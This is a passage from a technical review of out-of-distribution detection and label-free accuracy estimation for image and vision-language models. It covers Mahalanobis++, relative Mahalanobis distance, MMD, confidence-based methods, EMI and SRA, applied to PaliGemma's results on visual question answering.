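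$$\text{mean}=\sum_i(\lambda_i+\mu_i^2),\qquad \text{variance}=\sum_i(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i)$$

With many features of similar variance, the lengths of feature vectors would vary only slightly, as Mahalanobis distances do for Gaussian features. Lengths can vary more if a few directions account for most of the variance, but the earlier comparison with samples from the fitted Gaussians rules out this explanation for SwinV2-B.

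Müller and Hein also subtracted each image's class mean from its features and compared the quantiles of the result, along individual directions, with those of a normal distribution. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another image classifier, had heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. The exception was a vision transformer trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation, whose features were close to normal.

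Classes also differed in spread, which distorts distances computed with a shared covariance. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 along some direction. Their shared variance is 5, so the shared standard deviation is 2.24. An input 3 units from its class mean gets a distance of 1.34 in either class, although it is three standard deviations from the mean in the narrow class and only one in the wide class.

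In SwinV2-B, feature vector length and Mahalanobis distance were strongly linked. Images with longer vectors had larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. To test the link, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of unfamiliar images by a constant and left the familiar ones unchanged. The detector caught every unfamiliar image at twice the original vector length, but accepted them all as familiar at half the length and even at zero.

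A feature vector's length by itself isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either. In many of the models examined, natural photographs of unfamiliar objects had longer vectors than familiar photographs, while artificial noise had shorter ones.

### Scaling features to unit length

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its own length:

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}$$

Dividing each feature vector by its own length turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). The class means and covariance are estimated from the scaled training features, and each new input's features are scaled the same way before its distance is computed. This changes the distances, unlike dividing all vectors by one common number, and requires no retraining.

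After scaling, the features were closer to a normal distribution and the classes had more similar spreads. In SwinV2-B, the mean squared relative difference between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, which means the typical difference fell from 51% to 35%. False alarms also became more evenly distributed across classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the rejected 5% came from 728 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, up from 634 before scaling.

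Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five sets of unfamiliar images. For one set, NINCO, people checked every image to make sure it contained no objects from ImageNet's classes. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted at the same threshold.

| Model | NINCO, plain | NINCO, unit length | Five sets, plain | Five sets, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
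| SwinV2-B | 58.2 | 31.3 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 52.5 | 38.8 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 30.3 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B with augreg | 31.3 | 35.7 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Average of 44 models | 53.8 | 42.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Scaling improved the five-set average for 41 of the 44 models. The exceptions were ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with augreg, whose feature lengths already varied little. The average gain was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without one model, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, whose error fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

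Scaling features to unit length also helped the detector reject simple artificial images, such as noise. The detector failed on a type of image if it wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images of that type. Of 17 types, the plain detector failed on 10 with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a CLIP model. With scaling, it failed on none.

Later work supports the method but suggests that unit length isn't always the best choice. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by a power of its length:

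$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely across models and sets of unfamiliar images, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in feature length. Across 12 models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted averaged 37.2% with plain features and 36.0% with unit-length ones. Choosing β for each model from the geometry of the familiar data lowered the average to 35.3%. The gain from unit length is much smaller here than in the larger study, so it depends heavily on the models tested.

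*MahaVar* adds a term that measures how much an input's distances to the class means vary. This term improved on the plain distance, but by less than unit-length scaling did, and using both worked best. The paper also shows that distance to the nearest class can fail even when the features are well behaved, because an unfamiliar input may lie closer to some class mean than a familiar input does.

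### Subtracting a background distance

The relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues addresses a different problem, the many directions that add to the distance without helping to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. For each class *k*, it subtracts the squared single-Gaussian distance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)=(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

An input's score is the smallest value over all classes. Apart from a constant, it is −2 times the log of the features' likelihood under the best-fitting class divided by their likelihood under the training data as a whole.

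Along directions in which the classes don't differ, both Gaussians have the same mean and variance, so the two terms cancel. Only directions that distinguish the classes then affect the score. This matters most for near OOD inputs, which differ from the training data in only a few features.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. Two classes have means of −1 and 1 on the first of 1,024 features, and unfamiliar inputs have means of −3 and 3. The standard deviation is 0.25 throughout, and the other 1,023 features have the same distribution for all inputs. Each unfamiliar mean is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to the average squared distance. But the squared distance of familiar inputs averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the ranges overlap and the AUROC is 0.83. Subtracting the background distance removes the noise from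 the other features and raises the AUROC to 1.

The table gives their AUROCs on real data. CLINC consists of requests to a virtual assistant, and the genomics data are short DNA sequences from bacteria. For the genomics data, they pre-trained a separate version of BERT on DNA.

| Features | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
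| ViT, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, pre-trained only | CLINC | Requests with other intents | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | Requests with other intents | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| BERT, pre-trained only | Genomics | Other bacteria | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | Other bacteria | 0.559 | 0.720 |

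The relative distance helped every model that had not been fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, it made little difference except on the genomics data. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with labels makes most features distinguish between the classes, which leaves less noise to subtract.

The genomics task also shows that a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the test accuracy of a small network trained from scratch rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy.

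The most worrying result for the PaliGemma score is that a single Gaussian without classes had an AUROC of 0.529 for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, barely better than chance. With the datasets' roles reversed, the AUROC was 0.838. This score can match the class-conditional one on very different images, such as house numbers, but can be much weaker on near-OOD data.

Later tests mostly show that the relative distance helps least after fine-tuning. Janiak and colleagues found the largest gains in models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. In their 12 fine-tuned models, the plain and relative distances both wrongly accepted 37.2% of unfamiliar images on average. In Müller and Hein's 44 models, the relative distance lowered this average rate from 53.8% to 49.2% on NINCO, but only from 42.5% to 41.8% over all five sets. When they scaled the features to unit length, using the relative distance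 raised the five-set average from 34.9% to 38.9%.

With the relative distance, the order of the shifts in the earlier two-class example now matches their effect on accuracy. The average score is −0.33 for the original data and stays there when everything moves by (0, 5), because the second feature cancels out. It rises by only 0.02, to −0.31, after the move by (1, 0), even though accuracy drops ten points. It falls to −0.53 when the classes move apart and accuracy improves. Missing the move by (0, 5) is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether the inputs have changed.

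### Applying the repairs to PaliGemma

The PaliGemma scores from Huang and colleagues and from *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* use neither unit-length features nor a background distance. No published study appears to have tried these repairs on a fine-tuned vision-language model that writes free-form answers.

Unit-length scaling would be easier to try because it needs no classes. PaliGemma already rescales each token vector, but averaging the tokens brings back differences in length, so scaling the average would still have an effect. If *M* token vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√*M* as long. A sixteen-token question would then get an embedding half as long as a four-token question's. Real token vectors partly point the same way, so the effect would be weaker, but question length could still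 influence the score.

Scaling would also help explain why the average distances for VQAv2's validation data are lower than expected. If a few images with extreme feature lengths are the cause, scaling should bring the average image distance much closer to the expected 45.3. If the average barely changes, the method used to invert the covariance matrix becomes the likelier explanation.

The relative distance needs more preparation. With only one class, the class and background Gaussians are the same, so every input scores zero. Avoiding this would require defining classes, for instance by question type, or fitting the background Gaussian to a second, broader collection of images and questions. With a broader background, inputs that are unusual in both collections would score much lower. These might include blurred photographs from blind users, on which the model does badly.

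If either repair improved detection, that would not show that the score predicts accuracy better. In the two-class example, a detector more sensitive to the second feature would flag a harmless change more often. A detector that was better at spotting ImageNet-R's cartoons would flag more of the images that CLIP classifies more accurately than ordinary photographs. Janiak and colleagues themselves advise against basing deployment decisions on OOD scores alone.

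A direct test would compare the plain and repaired scores using the same fine-tuned PaliGemma model and the same ten test sets. The repaired score would need either a stronger correlation with accuracy among VQAv2 and the near sets, where the joint score's correlation is only −0.05, or a higher AUROC for wrong answers within individual sets. The test could use stored features and existing answers, without retraining the model.

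## Do other label-free measures predict accuracy better?

The Mahalanobis score is one of several measures that can be computed without correct answers for the new data. Another is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Huang and colleagues used to check their PaliGemma shift scores. The published MMD values offer little support for those scores.

### Maximum mean discrepancy on the same features

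MMD compares two samples through a kernel, a function that equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as points move apart. With the radial basis function kernel that Huang and colleagues chose, the squared MMD between distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from P, and *y* and *y*′ from Q. The result is zero if the distributions are the same, and positive if points tend to lie closer to points from their own distribution than to points from the other. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, MMD does not summarise the training data by a mean and a covariance.

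The table gives the values for PaliGemma after ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by 10,000, with 1,000 inputs from each dataset and γ set to 1.

| Embedding | VQAv2 | IV-VQA | VQA-Rephrasings | VQA-CE | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 20.17 | 20.20 | 20.13 | 20.28 | 21.98 | 23.07 |
| Question | 20.02 | 20.12 | 20.10 | 20.18 | 21.92 | 23.18 |
| Joint | 20.10 | 20.12 | 20.12 | 20.20 | 22.44 | 23.02 |

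Across these six sets, the joint values correlate with accuracy at −0.96, almost the same as the joint Mahalanobis score at −0.97. But a label that only separates the two far sets from the other four correlates at −0.94.

The values near 20 are suspicious. The simplest estimate of MMD from *n* points on each side is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

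The first two sums also compare every point with itself. Each self-comparison equals 1, which adds 1/*n* for each sample. With 1,000 points in each sample, that comes to 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002, or 20 on the scale of the table. This estimate is biased because it is above zero even when both samples come from the same source. An unbiased version leaves out the self-comparisons and would average zero in that case. Huang and colleagues don't specify which version they used, but a value of about 20 for VQAv2 compared with itself strongly suggests the biased one.

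It also suggests that the kernel was too narrow. If two embeddings differ by only 0.1 in each of 2,048 features, their squared distance is 20.48 and the kernel value is about 0.000000001. Pairs of distinct points then add almost nothing to the estimate, so it stays near 20 however far a test set moves from the training data. The low values for the near sets are therefore not evidence that these sets resemble VQAv2.

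With such a kernel, only points that nearly coincide can raise the value. A sample of 1,000 has about a million ordered pairs, and each pair of identical points adds 0.01 on the table's scale. The joint values for VQAv2 and the three near sets differ by at most 0.10, the amount ten such pairs would add.

Repeated questions might explain VizWiz's question value. If 18 of the 1,000 questions were the same, they would form 18 × 17 = 306 identical pairs and add 3.06, close to the observed excess of 3.18. "What is this?" is the most common question in VizWiz, so some questions certainly repeat. The image values would need a different explanation, perhaps blurred or dark photographs with nearly identical embeddings. MMD would be a real check on the Mahalanobis scores if its kernel were about as wide as the typical distance between points.

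### From a distance to an estimated accuracy

Neither MMD nor the Mahalanobis score is an estimate of accuracy. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, turned a distance into one for image classifiers. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu-\mu_{\text{test}}\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma_{\text{test}}-2(\Sigma\,\Sigma_{\text{test}})^{1/2}\big)$$

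If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared differences in mean and in standard deviation. It doesn't divide by the training variance, and it rises when a test set is either narrower or wider than the training data.

The average squared Mahalanobis distance and the Fréchet distance rank the two test sets in the earlier two-feature example in opposite order. The narrow set with a shifted mean has an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.75 and a Fréchet distance of 2.06 (1 + 1 + 0.06). The set with twice the training spread in the second feature has distances of 5 and 0.25. CV-VQA's counting questions probably form a narrow cluster, so it might not be the closest set to VQAv2 under the Fréchet distance.

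To learn how accuracy depends on distance, Deng and Zheng made altered copies of labelled image sets, 3,000 of handwritten digits and 1,600 of everyday photographs. They replaced the backgrounds and applied random combinations of changes such as rotation, shifted colours and altered brightness. Because they knew the labels, they could measure a classifier's accuracy on each copy. The rank correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs.

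This is stronger than the −0.78 for PaliGemma's joint score, but the altered sets all contain the same objects, so only the alterations make one set harder than another. The VQA sets also differ in what their questions are about.

Deng and Zheng then fitted a straight line from distance to accuracy and applied it to five real datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and USPS, which contains handwritten digits. They also trained a small neural network on the distance together with the mean and a compressed covariance of the features. As a simple baseline, they measured the share of images on which the classifier's confidence, its highest softmax probability, exceeded a fixed threshold.

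| Estimate of accuracy (%) | SVHN | USPS | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Line fitted to Fréchet distance | 26.3 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Neural network | 27.5 | 64.1 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| Share with confidence above 0.7 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Share with confidence above 0.9 | 7.0 | 32.9 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 81.3 |

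Distance predicted accuracy better than confidence on the digits. On the photographs, confidence with a threshold of 0.7 gave the best estimates, but choosing that threshold would require labels.

Caltech is another case of a large but harmless shift. Its images show objects against plain backgrounds, so they are easy to recognise but very unlike the cluttered training photographs. The fitted line therefore underestimated accuracy by almost 14 points. The neural network did better, perhaps because some of the altered sets also had plain backgrounds and high accuracy. Deng and Zheng warn that their method would fail on a test set of ambiguous or adversarial images, because none of the altered sets resembles one. AdVQA would pose the same problem.

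### Confidence and agreement

Average confidence is the simplest estimate of accuracy, but it is usually too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, corrected for this with the difference of confidences (DoC). It assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}}=\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-(\bar c_{\text{old}}-\bar c_{\text{new}})$$

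Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and an average confidence of 90% on held-out VQAv2 questions. If its average confidence falls 28 points to 62% on new questions, the difference of confidences (DoC) method subtracts those 28 points from the original accuracy, giving an estimate of 58%. Guillory and colleagues also tested the Fréchet distance and MMD as predictors of accuracy. They were surprised by how informative DoC alone was about both artificial and natural shifts.

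Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a 2022 method from Garg and colleagues, sets the confidence threshold using labelled examples from the original data. If the model has 86% accuracy on VQAv2, ATC sets the threshold so that 86% of its VQAv2 answers exceed it. If only half the answers to new questions exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 50%. ATC avoids the arbitrary choice between 0.7 and 0.9, but it assumes that an answer with a given confidence is as likely to be correct on new data as on the original data.

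Other methods compare several models. If you plot many models' accuracy on a new dataset against their accuracy on the original one and rescale both axes, the points often lie close to a line. Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so researchers can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the new dataset.

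As an example without the rescaling, suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of the original data agree on 70% of the new data, while pairs that agree on 80% of the original data agree on 55% of the new data. The line through these points has a slope of 1.5, so a model with 86% accuracy on the original data has an estimated accuracy of 64% on the new data. The estimate is too high if the models make the same mistakes on the new data, because shared errors count as agreement.

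### Effective mutual information

Models that write long answers need a different measure of success, because exact matching rarely works. Oh and colleagues define one from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For inputs *X*, reference answers *Y* and the model's answers *Ŷ*, their effective mutual information (EMI) is

$$\mathrm{EMI}=I(X;\hat Y)-I(X;Y)$$

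The subtraction accounts for the different amounts of information in different datasets' answers. Suppose the reference answers in one dataset carry 2 bits of information about the inputs and the model's answers carry 1.5. In a dataset of yes/no questions, the figures are 1 bit and 0.9. The model's answers carry more information in the first dataset, but they fall further short of the reference answers (−0.5 bits, compared with −0.1 for the yes/no questions).

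EMI does not compare each answer with the correct one. A model that outputs "no" whenever the correct answer is "yes", and "yes" whenever it is "no", has the highest possible mutual information and an accuracy of zero. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI is close to a standard measure of preference between answers, but only if the model's answers follow nearly the right distribution.

In practice, EMI tracked the win rate fairly well. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. For four LLaVA models, the rank correlations between the two were 0.65 to 0.79 across 34 artificial shifts, such as blur and typing errors, and 0.46 to 0.72 across 27 natural ones. EMI isn't label-free, since it needs reference answers, which came from GPT-4.

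The part closest to a shift score is an upper bound on how far EMI can fall between old data P and new data Q:

$$\mathrm{EMI}_P-\mathrm{EMI}_Q\le \hat H\Big(\sqrt{D(P_{\text{image}},Q_{\text{image}})}+\sqrt{D(P_{\text{text}},Q_{\text{text}})}\Big)+8\Delta^{1/4}$$

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. *Ĥ* is the combined uncertainty of the reference answer and the model's answer, taken at the input where it is largest. Δ measures how much the model's overall mix of answers differs from the reference mix, summed over both datasets.

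The bound assumes that the pairing of images with texts and the correct answer to a given input both stay the same. Without this assumption, Oh and colleagues need more terms, including one for changes in the correct answers. That term covers cases such as annotators beginning to write "unanswerable", but calculating it requires labels.

A large divergence allows a large loss but doesn't imply one. The bound is also loose. If the model's mix of answers differs from the reference mix by a divergence of 0.01 on each dataset, the last term is 8 × 0.02^(1/4), or about 3. That is more than twice the largest possible fall in EMI for yes/no questions, which is 1.39.

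The bound is more useful as a relative measure. Its correlation with the measured fall in EMI was 0.75 across the artificial shifts and 0.57 across the natural ones. Without Δ, which needs reference answers, the correlation was weaker but still moderate. Oh and colleagues calculated the image and text divergences with outside encoders, so these terms are the same for every model. The models still differed in how steeply EMI fell as the bound rose.

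Oh and colleagues also replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with MMD and found similar correlations, from 0.27 to 0.66. However, eight of the twelve correlations are identical to three decimals under both measures. Two different measures are unlikely to agree this closely, so this check may contain an error.

### Ranking models by the probabilities of their answers

A user choosing among several models may only want to know which is best on the new data. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether answer probabilities can identify that model. The study compared models such as LLaVA, InstructBLIP and PaliGemma on nine sets of visual questions, four of them multiple-choice. The paper gives the number of models as 47, 45 and 32 in different places.

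Their most successful scores use the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each token in an answer, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their NLLs are 0.11 and 0.69. The answer's score can be the higher of these, 0.69, or their average, 0.40. The model with the lowest average score over a dataset ranks first.

The table shows rank correlations with the models' true accuracy. The consistency score measures how similar five more sampled answers to each question are to the original answer. Tu and colleagues took the ATC threshold from other benchmarks.

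| Basis for ranking the models | GQA | TextVQA | DocVQA | MMMU | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token NLL | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Average token NLL | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Consistency of sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ATC | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on other benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

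Answer probabilities ranked the models better than accuracy on other benchmarks did. The results were uneven for more similar models. Among 15 versions of LLaVA trained in different ways, the highest token NLL had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on TextVQA but only 0.29 on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. The versions' accuracies on AI2D differed by only four points, which left little difference to rank them by.

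Labelling a few questions can work about as well as using a label-free score. Ranking the models by their accuracy on 50 labelled questions gave correlations of 0.92 on TextVQA and 0.98 on ChartQA, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for the highest token NLL. The NLL did better on AI2D (0.92 against 0.89) and MMMU (0.56 against 0.35). Someone who can label 50 questions may not need a label-free score to choose a model.

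Tu and colleagues also measured Fréchet distances between the datasets, using CLIP's features. The models tended to rank in a similar order on datasets with similar questions, and similarity between images mattered less. That fits the PaliGemma results, where the question score influenced the joint score more than the image score did. But the distance here predicts whether a ranking holds on another dataset, not how much accuracy a model loses.

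These results don't show that answer probabilities would rank PaliGemma's ten test sets correctly. Models ranked on one dataset all answer the same questions, whereas the ten test sets may differ in difficulty, which could distort their ranking.

Developers often don't release their training data, so distance from that data can't be used to choose among their models. *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem for CLIP-style models by using only the new images and the category names. The method assigns each image to the nearest category name, fits a Gaussian to each group, and checks whether the distances between groups match the distances between names. The distance between two groups includes a squared Mahalanobis distance between their means, but it describes the structure of the new data rather than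 its distance from the training data. The method needs a list of categories, which free-form question answering doesn't have.

### The same shift can harm one model more than another

A distance calculated from the inputs alone cannot show which models will stay accurate when the inputs change. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) address this problem for questions about whether an object is in a picture. They study cues that can suggest a wrong answer, such as a monitor and a mouse on a desk, which suggest a keyboard even if there is none.

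Their score, SRA, estimates the error of model *f* on new data as

$$\hat E_f=E_f+\sum_j R_{fj}\,d_j$$

*E*_f is the model's error on labeled source questions, where no cue misleads. *d*_j is the share of new questions where cue *j* misleads. *R*_fj is the model's reliance on cue *j*, meaning the extra error the cue causes when it misleads.

Mohammad and Younis measured reliance on scene context by erasing an object from each of 100 photographs and asking models whether it was there. They also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photographs and subtracted the error on those questions, to remove errors caused by the editing itself. A separate detector estimates *d*_j from the new images, so the candidate models don't have to process them.

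Suppose model A has a source error of 10% and a reliance of 30 points, and model B has a source error of 20% and a reliance of 5 points. A has the lower predicted error when the cue misleads on fewer than 40% of questions. At 80%, the predicted errors are 34% for A and 24% for B. The same shift adds 24 points to A's predicted error but only 4 to B's.

Mohammad and Younis registered their predictions before testing 21 models on new images from the Objects365 and OpenImages collections. The cue was misleading on 80% of the questions. Choosing the model with the lowest source error gave an error of 30.4%. Choosing by SRA gave 18.8%, within one percentage point of the best available model's error.

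Each method chose the same model on all eight test sets, so this evidence is less varied than the number of test sets might suggest. Picking the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hard part of POPE, an existing benchmark, would have led to the same choice as SRA. But over a wider range of test sets, that simpler rule had an average error 4.4 points above the best model's, compared with 2.2 for SRA.

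The prediction failed on COCO photographs. SRA's choice had an error of 6.4%, and the choice based on source error had 6.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The detector performed poorly there, but giving SRA the true share of misleading questions led to the same choice. A later analysis found that all 21 models answered about 70% of COCO's misleading questions correctly, compared with 31% on OpenImages. The cue misled just as often by definition, but it caused far fewer errors. SRA's predicted errors on the new COCO images averaged 35%, while the true errors averaged 8%, so its values are useful at best for ranking models.

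Mohammad and Younis also tested the main confidence and agreement methods. The table shows the difference in error, in percentage points, between the chosen model and the best of 30 models. Each figure is the worst average over different shares of misleading questions. In the first two columns, text pasted on the image denies that a visible object is there. In the other two, the scene suggests an object that is absent. The nuclear norm is high when a model is confident and uses all the possible answers.

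| Basis for choosing a model | Text, AMBER images | Text, COCO images | Scene, LVIS images | Scene, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 16.7 | 25.9 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| SRA | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| ATC | 40.6 | 43.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| DoC | 40.6 | 43.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Average confidence | 31.5 | 43.4 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| Agreement between models | 17.2 | 32.5 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| Nuclear norm | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 9.4 |

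The pasted text misled some models but only lowered their average confidence from 0.94 on clean images to 0.86, so ATC and DoC chose models that were confidently wrong. On questions where the scene was misleading, both did better than SRA, even though SRA received the true share of misleading questions there.

Agreement failed when most models made the same mistake. On web images that other researchers had selected because PaliGemma and a LLaVA model hallucinated objects in them, choosing a model by agreement led to an error 15.5 points above the best model's. SRA did almost as badly (14.3 points) until Mohammad and Younis calibrated its detector on labelled images from the same collection.

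SRA needs 650 to 1,200 labelled images of the new kind for that calibration. Choosing the model that is most accurate on 650 labelled questions from the test sets themselves could work nearly as well as SRA on Objects365 and OpenImages, and better on COCO. SRA also requires someone to name the misleading cue in advance. It has no obvious equivalent for AdVQA, whose questions cause models to fail in many different ways.

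### What each method needs

The table compares the methods by what they require and what they predict.

| Method | Correct answers needed | Runs the model on new data? | Models needed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | None | Yes | One | How unusual the inputs are |
| MMD | None | Yes | One | How much two sets of features differ |
| Fréchet distance with a fitted line | For original images, then altered | Yes | One | Accuracy on a dataset |
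| DoC and ATC | For original data | Yes | One | Accuracy on a dataset |
| Agreement on a line | For original data | Yes | Several | Accuracy of each model |
| EMI | Reference answers for new data | Yes | One | Quality of long answers |
| Image and text divergences | None | No, outside encoders | None | Possible loss of quality |
| Token NLL | None | Yes | Several | Ranking of models |
| SRA | For original data and a sample of the new kind | No | Several | Ranking of models |

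None of these studies compares Mahalanobis scores with confidence or agreement on the same fine-tuned vision-language model. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether PaliGemma's answer probabilities track accuracy across the ten sets. Such a test would take little extra compute, because the same run can produce both the joint embeddings and the answer probabilities.

AdVQA would be the most informative set, because the joint distance doesn't reflect the drop in accuracy there. Confidence might reveal part of that drop, but probably not all of it, since OFA-Large gave wrong answers with high confidence on some AdVQA questions.
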